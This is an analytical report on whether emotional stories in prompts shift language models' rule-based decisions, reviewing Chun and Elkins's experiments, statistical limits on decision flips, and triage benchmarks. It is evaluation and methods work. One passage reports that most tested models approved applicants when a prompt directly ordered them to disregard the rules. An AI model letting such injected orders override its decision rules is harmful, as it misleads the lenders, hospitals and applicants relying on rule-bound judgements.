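The first version of the study extends the method to ordered outcomes, with 360 responses to two cases.

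| Case | Correct answer | Accuracy | Reported drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI triage | ESI-3 | 97.2% | −1.1% |
| Loan tiering | Tier C | 100% | 0.0% |

Chun and Elkins give no confidence intervals, no results for individual models and no definition of drift for five levels. They usually define drift as the difference in approval rates, which does not apply to ESI levels. The change in the share of correct answers is a natural substitute. If each case had 180 responses, half of them with emotional text, then 97.2% means 175 correct answers. Under the substitute definition, a drift of −1.1% would be a difference of one answer, with 87 of 90 correct with the story and 88 of 90 correct with neutral text. The figures do not show whether the five wrong answers were too urgent or not urgent enough.

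Chun and Elkins drop this table from the later version, where they say they have defined the roles for five-level triage and tiered loan ratings but leave systematic testing to future work. The rest of their evidence concerns choices such as approve or deny.

### Results for two-way decisions

In the later version's main experiment, Chun and Elkins tested lightweight commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and open models such as Llama-3-8B. They used 14,618 of the 16,564 valid responses to compare stories with neutral text, and the other 1,946 were evidence controls. The rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with stories than with neutral text. The 95% interval, from −1.7 to +1.4 points, was well inside their ±3-point equivalence margin.

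More intense stories did not have larger effects. Drift was −0.1 points at the lowest intensity, +0.6 at the middle and −0.6 at the highest. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), a separate study of reasoning and knowledge tasks, similarly found that emotional openings usually changed average accuracy only slightly and that stronger emotion added little. However, the effects differed between tasks, models and emotions, so a small average can hide larger shifts in particular settings.

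Individual decisions changed more often than the average suggests. Of 6,734 matched pairs, 194 (2.9%) had different decisions. The decision was more favourable with the story in 88 of these pairs and less favourable in 106. Chun and Elkins attribute the changes to random variation because the two directions nearly balance, but real effects in opposite directions could also balance. A better check would be to compare the 2.9% with how often decisions differ among the 20 repeats of each neutral prompt.

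Random variation is a less convincing explanation for the flips in the first version's main experiment, which used a temperature of 0. Chun and Elkins counted 759 flips among 12,113 responses and reported a flip rate of 6.3%. Each pair contains two responses, so at least 12.5% of pairs must have flipped, which is consistent with their figures of about 8% to 20% for individual models. The flips again split almost evenly, with 373 toward approval and 386 toward refusal, so the stories did not help applicants overall. Some of the flips could still be real effects of the wording.

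In the later experiment, the interval for the change in favourable decisions included zero for seven of the eight models. The exception was Mistral-7B, a small open model, which made favourable decisions 2.6 percentage points less often with stories than with neutral text (−4.5 to −0.5). But Mistral also failed to return a usable answer 63 more times with neutral text than with stories, and Chun and Elkins calculate that these missing answers alone could account for the shift.

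It is unclear how precise the results for single models are. One table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a drift of −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.5. Another table groups models by training method, and Claude is the only model in its group. That table gives a drift of −0.4 points, with an interval from −4.5 to +3.7. Only the first interval fits inside the ±3-point margin.

The models passed 82.2% of the evidence controls. In four loan and triage cases they passed 97% to 100% of the time, so they could change a decision when a decisive number changed. In two of the grade appeals, which depend on whether a student's documents are good enough, they passed 44.1% and 55.3% of the time. The lack of drift in those two cases is weak evidence that the models resist stories, because they often didn't respond to relevant evidence either. Pass rates varied by model, from 66.4% for xAI's Grok 4.1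 Fast to 94.8% for DeepSeek V3.

### Removing the help

The prompts told the models to ignore the stories, so the main result might only show that models follow instructions. Chun and Elkins therefore ran more experiments in which they removed some of the help the models had been given or changed the task.

| Change | Valid responses in the experiment | Drift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
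| No instruction to ignore the story | 8,591 | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Story placed among the facts, and no rule against stories | 10,473 | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| No field for ignored information | 5,749 | −0.1 | −3.5 to +3.3 |
| Reply in ordinary prose | 5,645 | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Models that reason before answering | 581 | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |
| Unfamiliar thresholds | 480 | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 |

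All six intervals include zero, so none of these changes made the models clearly susceptible to stories. But all six also extend beyond the ±3-point margin, so none of the experiments rules out an effect that Chun and Elkins would consider meaningful. They describe eight of ten experiments as lying entirely within the margin, but only three of twelve do according to the intervals in their summary of the experiments.

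In the experiment without "ignore" instructions, the story appeared as an applicant's statement. Chun and Elkins ran this experiment on only three open models because, they say, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the case). However, Chun and Elkins changed the prompts for those companies' models in other experiments.

The rules for each role also include a line that makes such stories inadmissible. For the second experiment in the table, Chun and Elkins deleted that line and moved the story into the list of facts, as an entry beside the credit score or vital signs. This produced the largest drift of the six. The entry still had its own label, so the models could easily tell the story from the facts. That could be harder in a real triage note, where a relative's plea may share a sentence with the patient's symptoms.

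A credit score of 680 and an oxygen saturation of 92% are common cutoffs, so the models may have learned the right answers to such cases during training. To address this possibility, Chun and Elkins replaced the lending limits with a credit score of 723 and a debt-to-income ratio of 37.5%, which are unlikely to appear in any textbook. Three models applied the new limits with almost no drift, but with only 480 responses, the true effect could be several points in either direction.

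The models did detect the stories. In the main experiment, 53.9% of replies to emotional text listed something emotional among the ignored information, compared with 4.8% of replies to neutral text. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, mentioned the story and explicitly rejected it every time.

Chun and Elkins suggest that this behaviour comes from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. For comparison, they tested Qwen3 8B without that training. It could not do the task, failing to give a valid answer 68.3% of the time. The 152 usable answers do not show whether tuning also creates resistance to stories, because they are consistent with a drift anywhere from −17.6 to +13.9 points.

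Most of the eight models complied when the prompt directly ordered them to approve regardless of the rules, so resistance to stories doesn't imply resistance to manipulation in general.

Chun and Elkins did not test whether a story has more influence when it comes before the facts. All their prompts were in English. Each was a single message, so the results don't cover conversations in which someone keeps pleading after a refusal.

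### Cases that leave room for judgement

Chun and Elkins also wrote three cases, one from each field, that they meant to be ambiguous. Average drift across the three was +2.3 points (interval −2.7 to +7.1), but the models' results differed greatly from case to case.

The loan applicant barely meets every requirement, with a credit score of exactly 680 and a debt ratio of 39.8%, but the rule still gives a clear answer. The models approved this applicant every time, with or without a story. The triage patient has an oxygen saturation of exactly 92%, a heart rate of 118 and confusion that comes and goes. The models gave this patient priority in 74.3% of responses, so the case was difficult for them, yet the story lowered the rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

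In the grade appeal, a student has completed 40% of an assignment, and the model must decide whether this counts as "substantial progress". Stories raised the approval rate by 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9), more than in any other case in the study. The increase came from two models, Llama-3-8B and Grok 4.1 Fast, whose approval rates rose by 50.0 and 36.8 points. Given the 8.2-point average, the rates of the other six models must have fallen by about 3.5 points on average.

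Chun and Elkins treat this result as a hypothesis to test, because many comparisons will produce a few large differences by chance. Their caution is reasonable, since each model answered each version of the case only about 20 times. But a 50-point shift means that about 10 of 20 answers changed, which chance alone would produce in fewer than 1 comparison in 100, and the second-largest shift occurred in the same case. One case cannot establish a pattern. However, this one is closer to full triage than the nine main cases are, because the decision depends on a phrase with no fixed meaning, as it often does at the high-risk step of the ESI.

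Five immigration cases tested emotional stories in a field where such stories are often extreme. The rules are mostly numerical. For example, a sponsor's income must be at least 125% of the poverty guideline, and an asylum seeker must apply within 365 days. Drift was +0.8 points (interval +0.4 to +1.1), which is statistically detectable but inside the ±3-point margin. Nearly all of it came from Llama-3-8B, which shifted by 6.1 points, while six of the eight models did not shift at all. Llama also passed only 45.4% of the evidence controls, which suggests that it had trouble with the rules themselves. In the asylum case, stories of torture and persecution changed no model's approval rate.

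Chun and Elkins left out cases whose rules had broad exceptions, because a hardship story might legitimately support an exception. This keeps legitimate uses of the story out of the test, but it also excludes the decisions in which an official has the most reason to read the story closely.

### Stronger stories and a 43% flip rate

For a pilot experiment, Chun and Elkins had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 27 stronger stories, three for each of the nine main cases. Of each three, one was as emotional as possible, one hinted at new evidence, and one applied pressure from authority or other people. Net drift across 2,054 responses was +0.6 points (−3.6 to +4.8), and Chun and Elkins concluded that the stories made no meaningful difference. Yet the reported flip rate was 43.2%, about 15 times the rate in the main experiment.

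Chun and Elkins explain that the pilot was a first screening with only five repeats per prompt, that they had to substitute some models, and that the stories with hints come close to being evidence. None of this accounts for such a high flip rate, and they do not discuss it.

A matching error could produce a flip rate of about 45% even if the stories had no effect. This could happen if the analysis compared the reply to one case with a story against the reply to a different case without one. If the share of favourable decisions is $p$, two unrelated replies disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. In the main cases $p$ is about 34%, so this probability is about 45%.

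The other possibility is that the stories changed many decisions. Chun and Elkins checked that each story pushed toward the wrong answer for its case. A successful story would therefore raise approvals in the six cases that call for refusing or waiting, and lower them in the three that call for a favourable decision. These effects would partly cancel, which makes net drift a poor measure for this pilot. But they would cancel almost completely only if the stories succeeded about twice as often in the three cases as in the six. The matching error seems more likely, because it doesn't require this coincidence and predicts a rate close to the reported one. The accuracy in each case, with and without the story, would show which explanation is right.

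### The comparison with people

Chun and Elkins claim that emotional framing affects people about 100 times as much as it affects these models. They make the comparison with Cohen's $h$, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The effect size $h$ is 0.003 for the models. The range used for people, taken from earlier research, is 0.3 to 0.8. If 35% of applicants normally got approval, an effect of 0.3 would raise that to about 50%, and an effect of 0.8 to about 74%.

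No human participants judged the nine cases, so the comparison depends on earlier research having measured the same thing, and much of it did not. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005), one source for the human range, combines experiments that present the same information in different words. In the best-known example, people choose between saving a third of a group for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Most prefer the certain option when the wording is about lives saved, and the gamble when it is about deaths. In another, people rate ground beef as tastier when it is labeled 75% lean than when it is labeled 25% fat. These effects are real, but neither comes from telling a distressing story to someone applying a cutoff.

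Chun and Elkins also misreport this review's findings. They list 230 results with an average effect of 0.31, but Piñon and Gambara analysed 151 effects from 51 papers and found averages of 0.26 to 0.44 for three kinds of framing.

Research on jurors is a closer match, since a judge may tell a jury to disregard something it has heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it supported. A judge's instruction to disregard the evidence did not fully remove the effect. Chun and Elkins put this effect at 0.30 to 0.45.

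Even here, the task is different, because inadmissible evidence often bears on whether the defendant is guilty. An illegally recorded confession is relevant, but the law excludes it for other reasons. A hardship story has no bearing on whether a credit score of 672 reaches 680. Jurors also have to weigh a body of evidence, while the loan officer in the mortgage case only has to compare numbers with limits.

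The effect on people also depends on the material. *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) reports two experiments in which jurors ignored neutral inadmissible evidence. But jurors who heard unusual inadmissible evidence leaned more toward conviction than those who had not heard it.

Even if the human range were right, the figure of 100 would be far too precise, because dividing by a number close to zero gives an unstable ratio. The interval for the models' average drift extends to −1.7 points, an $h$ of about 0.036 in absolute value, and the lower end of the human range is only about eight times that.

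In a Bayesian analysis, Chun and Elkins calculate that their results are 18.7 times as probable if stories have no effect as they are if stories affect models about as much as they affect people. The ratio falls to 6.2 when they assume that any effects would be smaller. The data are therefore strong evidence against a large average effect in these cases and weaker evidence against a small one.

Chun and Elkins acknowledge that the human comparison is indirect and say the most important next step is to test people on identical cases. People with a written rule to refuse anyone below 680 might refuse the mortgage applicant nearly every time, with or without the story, and the gap between people and models would almost disappear. In the appeal about "substantial progress", some models could even be swayed more than people, because Llama-3-8B's 50-point shift corresponds to an $h$ of at least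 1.05, above the whole human range.

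## Can high accuracy rule out distractor effects?

In the five-level test by Chun and Elkins, models chose the correct triage level 97.2% of the time and the correct loan tier 100% of the time. With accuracy that high, the emotional stories can't have changed many answers in the test. But the test covered only two cases, which is too few to establish whether the stories would change the answers for other patients and applicants.

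### How accuracy limits flips

Suppose a model answers the same case twice, once with neutral text and once with a distractor. Because the distractor is irrelevant, the correct level is the same both times. If the two answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong. With $y_i$ as the correct level for case $i$, $a_i$ as the answer with neutral text and $b_i$ as the answer with the distractor,

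$$\mathbb{1}[a_i\neq b_i]\le \mathbb{1}[a_i\neq y_i]+\mathbb{1}[b_i\neq y_i]$$

Averaging over all cases gives

$$\text{flip rate}\le e_N+e_D$$

where $e_N$ is the error rate with neutral text and $e_D$ is the error rate with the distractor.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* for two separately trained models that classify the same items, and the argument also holds for one model given two prompts. The proof in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. When distance is measured in levels, the same rule means that the mean absolute shift can't exceed the sum of the two mean absolute errors.

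A hospital that has tested a model only on ordinary notes can't use this limit, because it doesn't know $e_D$, the model's error rate with the distractor. Even if the model got every ordinary note right, its flip rate would equal $e_D$, which could be anything. The limit also doesn't apply to patients whose correct level is in dispute.

At lower accuracy, the limit is too high to be useful. A model as accurate as the nurses in the ESI handbook's studies (59%) could change up to 82% of its answers. Accuracy also doesn't determine how far below the limit the flip rate is. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier five times. Each copy was right about 91.7% of the time, yet two copies typically disagreed on about 8% of the images. Removing all randomness from the training left accuracy about the same but reduced the disagreement to zero.

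Chun and Elkins don't report how they divided the 360 responses in the five-level test, but the even split assumed earlier is plausible. A split of 120 and 240, for example, couldn't produce 97.2% for either group. If the split was even and drift means the change in the share of correct answers, the models made 3 errors in 90 triage responses with the story and 2 in 90 without it. In that case, between 1 and 5 of the 90 pairs flipped (1.1% to 5.6%), depending on how many of the errors fell in the same pairs.

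For the loan applicant, every answer was correct, so no pair flipped. The reported 0.0% drift follows from the 100% accuracy and is not a separate finding.

The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for the two-way experiment in the first version of the study. That experiment had 759 flips, and with only two possible answers, each flip contains exactly one wrong answer. If the pairs were matched correctly, the models made at least 759 errors, or 6.3% of all responses. In the five-level test they made 5 errors in 360 responses, or 1.4%, despite having more wrong answers to choose from, so the two cases in that test were probably easy.

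### Ninety pairs from one applicant

Even for the one triage patient, the test is imprecise. With 90 responses per version, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −7 to +5 percentage points, well beyond the ±3-point margin that Chun and Elkins use elsewhere.

For the loan applicant, who had no flips, there is a shortcut. If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of roughly

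$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. With 90 pairs and no flips, the limit is 3.3%.

But that limit applies only to further runs of the same applicant. For a claim about applicants in general, $n$ is the number of applicants, which is 1. The rule of three is too rough when $n$ is that small, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%. Finding one applicant whose tier didn't change is therefore compatible with the story changing almost everyone else's.

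To see why the extra runs don't help, suppose a story always changes the tier of 10% of applicants and never affects the rest. A test of 90 different applicants would miss this effect less than once in 10,000 tries, but a test that runs one randomly chosen applicant 90 times would miss it 90% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the general result that any positive correlation between responses makes zero observed failures more likely, and therefore weaker evidence.

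The loss of information can be modest or extreme. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Even a weak correlation between responses to the same prompt (0.171) made them equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Its checking program counts sentences instead of rows, and it gave no results for 38 subgroups because they were too small.

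Rewording a case doesn't make it a new case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* groups translations of one question into a single cluster, and 50 paraphrases of one patient's notes should also be grouped into one cluster.

A report of a distractor test should give results per case as well as per run, because neither can be reliably calculated from the other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a harmful response. That supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but the share of responses that are harmful is unknown. The five-level test has the opposite problem, since it has hundreds of responses but only two cases.

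### When every correct answer is in the middle

The correct answers in the five-level test, ESI level 3 and tier C, were both middle levels. A program that ignored the case and always answered "3" or "C" would have scored 100% with no drift. The models did not do exactly this, since they gave five other answers to the triage case, but a strong tendency to choose the middle level would produce nearly the same results. Language models do tend to favour middle levels on real records.

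Kappa, the agreement score that corrects for chance, exposes the problem. Suppose the correct level is always 3 and the model assigns level $j$ to $n_j$ of the $n$ responses. All the responses are in one row of the confusion matrix, so the number expected by chance in each cell of that row is

$$E_{3j}=\frac{n\times n_j}{n}=n_j=O_{3j}$$

The expected errors equal the observed errors, so kappa is 0. The triage case therefore has a kappa of 0 despite 97.2% accuracy, whichever levels the five wrong answers were. If every answer is also 3, as with the loan applicant's tier C, both error totals are 0 and kappa is 0 divided by 0. In this situation, the kappa function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, *cohen_kappa_score*, gives a warning and returns "not a number" by default.

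Statisticians usually treat this sort of behaviour as a defect of kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes how kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything, if most cases fall in one category. In an example from *Beyond kappa* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2020), two raters agree on 9,913 of 10,000 cases, but kappa is only 0.23. Casagrande and colleagues propose a replacement that divides the information the raters share by the information in the less varied set of ratings. When the correct level never changes, that set contains no information, so their measure is also 0 divided by 0. No agreement score can show that a model distinguishes between levels if every case in the test has the same correct level.

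Evidence controls solve this problem, but a five-level test needs one control for each level. The table shows how a tester could build them from the two opening examples in this report, the woman with abdominal pain and the loan applicant, using the invented credit tiers for the loan.

| Correct level | Triage case | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She needs help with breathing | Score 750, debt ratio 28%, no late payments |
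| 2 | She is newly confused | Score 710, debt ratio 35%, one late payment |
| 3 | Original case | Score 672, debt ratio 38.5%, one late payment |
| 4 | Her only complaint is painful urination, and she needs a urine test | Score 640, other facts as in the original |
| 5 | She only needs a repeat prescription | Score 600, other facts as in the original |

One evidence control would not be enough for the five-level test. A program that put confused patients in level 2 and everyone else in level 3 would pass a control based on confusion, but it could never assign levels 1, 4 or 5. Chun and Elkins report no evidence controls for this test.

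Middle-level cases do belong in a test, because a distractor can move them in either direction.

### Why clear cases rarely change

Suppose a language model's judgement of a patient is a hidden severity score from 0 to 100. Cuts at 20, 40, 60 and 80 divide the scores into five levels, with level 1 the most severe. A distractor adds a small amount, $\delta$, to the score $s$. The level changes only if a cut lies between $s$ and $s+\delta$.

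If $\delta$ is 2, a patient with a score of 50 moves to 52 and stays in level 3, while a patient with a score of 59 moves to 61 and enters level 2. When scores are spread evenly, the 8% of patients who are within 2 points below one of the four cuts change level. But if every patient in the test has a score of 50, the test can't detect the distractor's effect unless $\delta$ is at least 10. A shift of 10 would change the level of 40% of patients with evenly spread scores.

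Real models' answers vary, so adding random noise to the score is more realistic. This leads to the cumulative-odds model described earlier, in which a distractor multiplies the odds of an answer. If a distractor cuts the odds of the correct answer by a third, the probability of a correct answer falls from 99% to 98.5% in a clear case and from 50% to 40% in an evenly balanced one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a tester would need to run the clear case about 8,000 times with the distractor and 8,000 times without it. The balanced case would need only about 400 runs of each.

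High accuracy on a case suggests that the case is far from any cutoff. Choosing cases that models answer almost perfectly therefore tends to exclude those in which a distractor's effect would be visible.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared retrained image classifiers. They found that a prediction was less likely to flip when the gap in probability between the classifier's two most likely answers was wide. But retraining also changed the probabilities substantially, so not all flips came from near ties. A strong distractor could likewise change the decision in a clear case, and the threshold model does not predict how large $\delta$ will be.

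How close a case is to a model's cutoff depends on how the model responds, which may not match how close the numbers are to the written limit. In the later version of Chun and Elkins's study, for example, the models had no difficulty with a credit score of exactly 680. A triage patient with an oxygen saturation of 96% and a heart rate of 88 was comfortably within the limits, yet this case had the largest drift of the nine main cases, at −3.1 points. The interval for that drift included zero, so the story may have had no effect, but the models' answers clearly varied.

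Decisions about an uncertain case won't necessarily change with every distractor, either. The story barely changed decisions about the patient with borderline vital signs, but the interval ran from about −11 to +11 points, so this is weak evidence against an effect.

The mix of clear and boundary cases determines the overall flip rate. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are clear cases in which a relative's remark never changes the level, and 10% are boundary cases in which it changes the level 30% of the time. The overall flip rate is

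$$0.9\times 0\%+0.1\times 30\%=3\%$$

The accuracy limit allows this even if the model is right 98.5% of the time in both versions. A test of only clear cases would show no changes, and a random sample of patients would show a rate of change that looks negligible. But every patient whose level changed would be one whose urgency was already hard to judge.

### What a test of clear cases is worth

Many real decisions are clear-cut, so finding no effect on clear cases is still useful. If a plea for sympathy could get an applicant with a score of 672 past a limit of 680, a lender would have good reason not to use the model. Chun and Elkins provide fairly strong evidence against a failure of that size, at least on average and for the kinds of case they tested. Their two-way experiments support this conclusion much better than the five-level test does.

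Distractors that change only borderline decisions can still do harm if the changes run in one direction. When experienced nurses would split between levels 2 and 3, a changed answer may do little harm in any single case, since either level is defensible and a human nurse might have been swayed too. But if a relative's reassurance regularly moves borderline patients from level 2 to level 3, those patients wait longer than equally ill patients who came alone.

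In credit, a written rule can settle even boundary cases. But a lender with such a complete rule can calculate the tier with ordinary software and use a language model only to extract the numbers from documents. The model's judgement matters most when the rules don't fully determine the tier, and evidence from well-specified cases is weakest for those decisions.

### What a convincing null result would need

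A convincing test would use many distinct cases at all five levels, including some near each of the four boundaries. The tester would run each case with and without the distractor, repeat the neutral version to measure the noise floor, and include evidence controls that, between them, change the correct answer to every level. The tester would also set the equivalence margins in advance and report the full transition matrix, with flips reported separately for clear and boundary cases.

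A tester can find boundary cases by running the neutral version of each candidate several times and keeping the candidates whose answers split. The test itself needs fresh runs, because some cases will have split by chance the first time. Reusing those runs would overstate the noise floor and could hide an effect.

The number of cases needed depends on the noise floor and on the margin, which is the smallest effect the tester wants to rule out. The figures below give the test an 80% chance of showing that any excess over the floor is below the margin, assuming the distractor has no effect. Each case has one pair of neutral runs and a separate pair with one neutral and one distractor run. The calculation treats the two pairs as independent.

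| Noise floor in boundary cases | Cases needed for a 5-point margin | Cases needed for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 240 | About 650 |
| 10% | About 450 | About 1,240 |
| 20% | About 790 | About 2,200 |

Running each case more times would reduce these numbers somewhat by averaging out random variation, but it could not make up for having only a few cases. The tester also needs several examples of each kind of distractor. Finding no effect from pleas of hardship would not show that a colleague's opinion or an applicant's race has no effect.

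The computing cost is small. Chun and Elkins paid $5.35 for the 16,564 responses in their later main experiment. Most of the expense would come from collecting hundreds of realistic boundary cases and having clinicians or underwriters check that the added sentence is irrelevant to each one.

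## How accurate are language models at five-level triage on realistic cases?

Language models do much worse on realistic emergency cases than on cases with stated thresholds. In tests from 2026, their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) against the reference Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level ranged from almost zero to 0.70. In most of these tests, the reference was the level one nurse recorded, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often nurses are wrong.

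### Nurses' own error rate

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) checked the levels that nurses assigned in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. The total excludes visits where no level was recorded or the patient left early. By the study's definitions, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of these visits. The level was not urgent enough in 3.3% and too urgent in 28.9%.

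Sax and colleagues judged each triage level by the care the patient later received. A level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if they needed a critical treatment, such as a ventilator, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of hospital resource. A triage nurse can't know what will happen later, so some of the decisions counted as errors were reasonable.

The study probably also overstates over-triage. It counts a level 2 patient who used fewer than two resources as over-triaged, although the ESI assigns level 2 for danger, confusion or severe distress, whatever resources the patient needs. The study also left stitches out of its resource count because the hospitals' records did not list them reliably. It would therefore count a patient who needed only stitches as over-triaged at level 4, which is the correct level under the ESI.

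The under-triage rate depends on which patients are counted. It is 3.3% of all visits, but few patients are critically ill. Among patients who had a critical treatment, nurses put 34.1% in levels 3 to 5. Among the sickest, who needed lifesaving care within an hour of arrival, nurses put 60.9% below level 1, mostly in level 2.

Under-triage was also three times as common at some hospitals as at others. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to receive too low a priority. A model that matched these records perfectly would reproduce that disparity.

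A hospital record contains the triage level assigned by one nurse, so it can't be used to measure how often two nurses would agree. Written cases are better for measuring agreement because many nurses can rate the same patient. The Belgian nurses described earlier matched an answer key 77.5% of the time, with a QWK of 0.92. But written cases leave out the noise and hurry of a real department, and everyone who rates them has the same information.

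The main effect of nurses' errors on tests of models is to limit the score an accurate model can get. If nurses' levels are right about two-thirds of the time, a model that was always right would match only about two-thirds of them.

### Eleven models on conversations from hospital records

Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark, EHR2Dial-Triage, from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of anonymized emergency department records. One language model played the nurse and received the patient's vital signs and earlier diagnoses. Another played the patient and received the symptoms, medicines and pain score. Neither received the recorded ESI level. A checking step linked each fact in the conversation to the record. This produced 4,041 conversations, typically with about eight questions and answers.

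Eleven models then read the same finished conversations and chose a triage level for each patient. The table shows the models with the best and worst QWK, plus three from near the top of the ranking.

| Model | QWK | Macro-F1 | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.517 | 0.321 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.411 | 0.293 | 46.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.404 | 0.253 | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.400 | 0.277 | 37.3% |
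| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.052 | 0.179 | 62.1% |

The F1 score for a triage level is high only if the model assigns that level to most of the patients who belong there and to few others. Macro-F1 is the average of the five levels' F1 scores, and a perfect model scores 1. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored only 0.321, so it must have done badly at several levels.

The model's 41.3% isn't directly comparable with the nurses' 3.3%, because Sax and colleagues compared nurses with the care that patients later received, while Zhu and colleagues compared models with nurses. If the nurses in MIMIC-IV-ED also tended to choose levels that were too urgent, some of the models' "under-triage" was correct, but the benchmark can't show how much.

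Most of the models with enough severe errors to analyse were at least as confident when they put a level 1 or 2 patient in level 4 or 5 as when they were right, so low confidence was a poor warning of these errors. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made such errors. A hospital using either model could catch some of them by having a nurse review low-confidence decisions.

Zhu and colleagues also had each model act as the nurse. GLM-4.7-Flash was the best at interviewing, drawing out 68% of what the patient could report within ten rounds, but the worst at choosing a triage level, so the two skills are evidently separate.

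The later answers in these conversations contained useful evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on other patients' records and gave it the facts in the order they came up in each conversation. Its accuracy rose as it received more facts and reached 59% by the tenth round, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

### Ranking patients in pairs

Pokharel and colleagues, who had models compare patients in pairs, also used emergency visits from the MIMIC database. They tested three small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on one group of 30 patients and another of 500.

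They measured consistency within a run by counting circular triples, in which a model puts patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Llama produced the fewest circular triples on the emergency cases, but its rankings changed the most from run to run. Qwen had the most stable rankings and the most circular triples. Neither result shows how accurate the rankings were.

The share of circular triples stayed about the same as the researchers added patients. They took this as evidence that the models' mistakes don't become rarer as the difference in urgency between patients grows, which would be worrying in triage. But they drew the smaller groups at random from one large set of comparisons, and random draws leave the expected share unchanged whatever kind of mistakes a model makes, so the result doesn't show whether the models confuse very sick patients with healthy ones.

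### Choosing a level as the conversation unfolds

Srirag and colleagues tested six models on 425 records from MIMIC-IV-ED. The models first read each complete record. They then read a simulated nurse-patient conversation about the same patient in five instalments and chose a level after each one. The first instalment was the opening four turns, in which the patient gives the chief complaint (the main reason for coming in). Each later instalment added a quarter of the remaining turns. A second set contained 50 conversations written by two experienced emergency clinicians.

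| Model | QWK on complete record | QWK after first four turns | QWK after whole conversation | QWK after whole clinician-written conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.507 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.544 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.629 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.580 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.614 |
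| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.481 |

All six models scored much lower on the simulated conversations than on the records, and giving them more than the first four turns did not help. The two Qwen models got clearly worse as the conversation went on. For the other four, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

The models did better on the clinician-written conversations, scoring from 0.41 to 0.69 across all instalments. Four of the six models scored above 0.60 at some point, which is substantial by the usual labels for kappa, although Srirag and colleagues describe performance in conversation as "fair-to-moderate". The set is small (40 in the charts instead of 50), and the 95% interval for the best final score, 0.629, runs from 0.37 to 0.83.

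The models had their extended reasoning turned off in these tests. Srirag and colleagues also tried turning it on, asking for a plan before the answer, and taking a majority vote of five runs. All three lowered every model's final score on both sets compared with the plain prompt. A vote among different models would probably not help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. By the end of the simulated conversations, QWK between pairs of models averaged 0.73, far above any model's agreement with the reference.

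Three clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations in instalments. After each instalment, they could choose a triage level or wait for more, as the models could. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 (the paper's abstract leaves out the highest score and gives the range as 0.887 to 0.929). The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, and the two smallest models scored close to zero. The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models, which made 68% to 89% of their decisions by the halfway point across all 425 conversations.

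The size of this gap is uncertain. Gemma-4-31B never scored below 0.457 on the full set, where it had to answer after every instalment. Its score of 0.295 on the sample of 50 may therefore reflect poor timing or unusually hard cases.

The clinicians, by contrast, scored surprisingly high. One had worked in emergency departments for two years, one for a year and one for three months, yet they agreed with nurses' recorded levels about as well as the trained Belgian nurses agreed with an answer key. All three were co-authors, but they did not see the reference levels. Hints in the conversations may explain the high scores. Srirag and colleagues generated the conversations from cases with known levels, and the program might have written patients to fit their levels. Even so, the models did far worse on the same text.

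### Removing and moving the opening complaint

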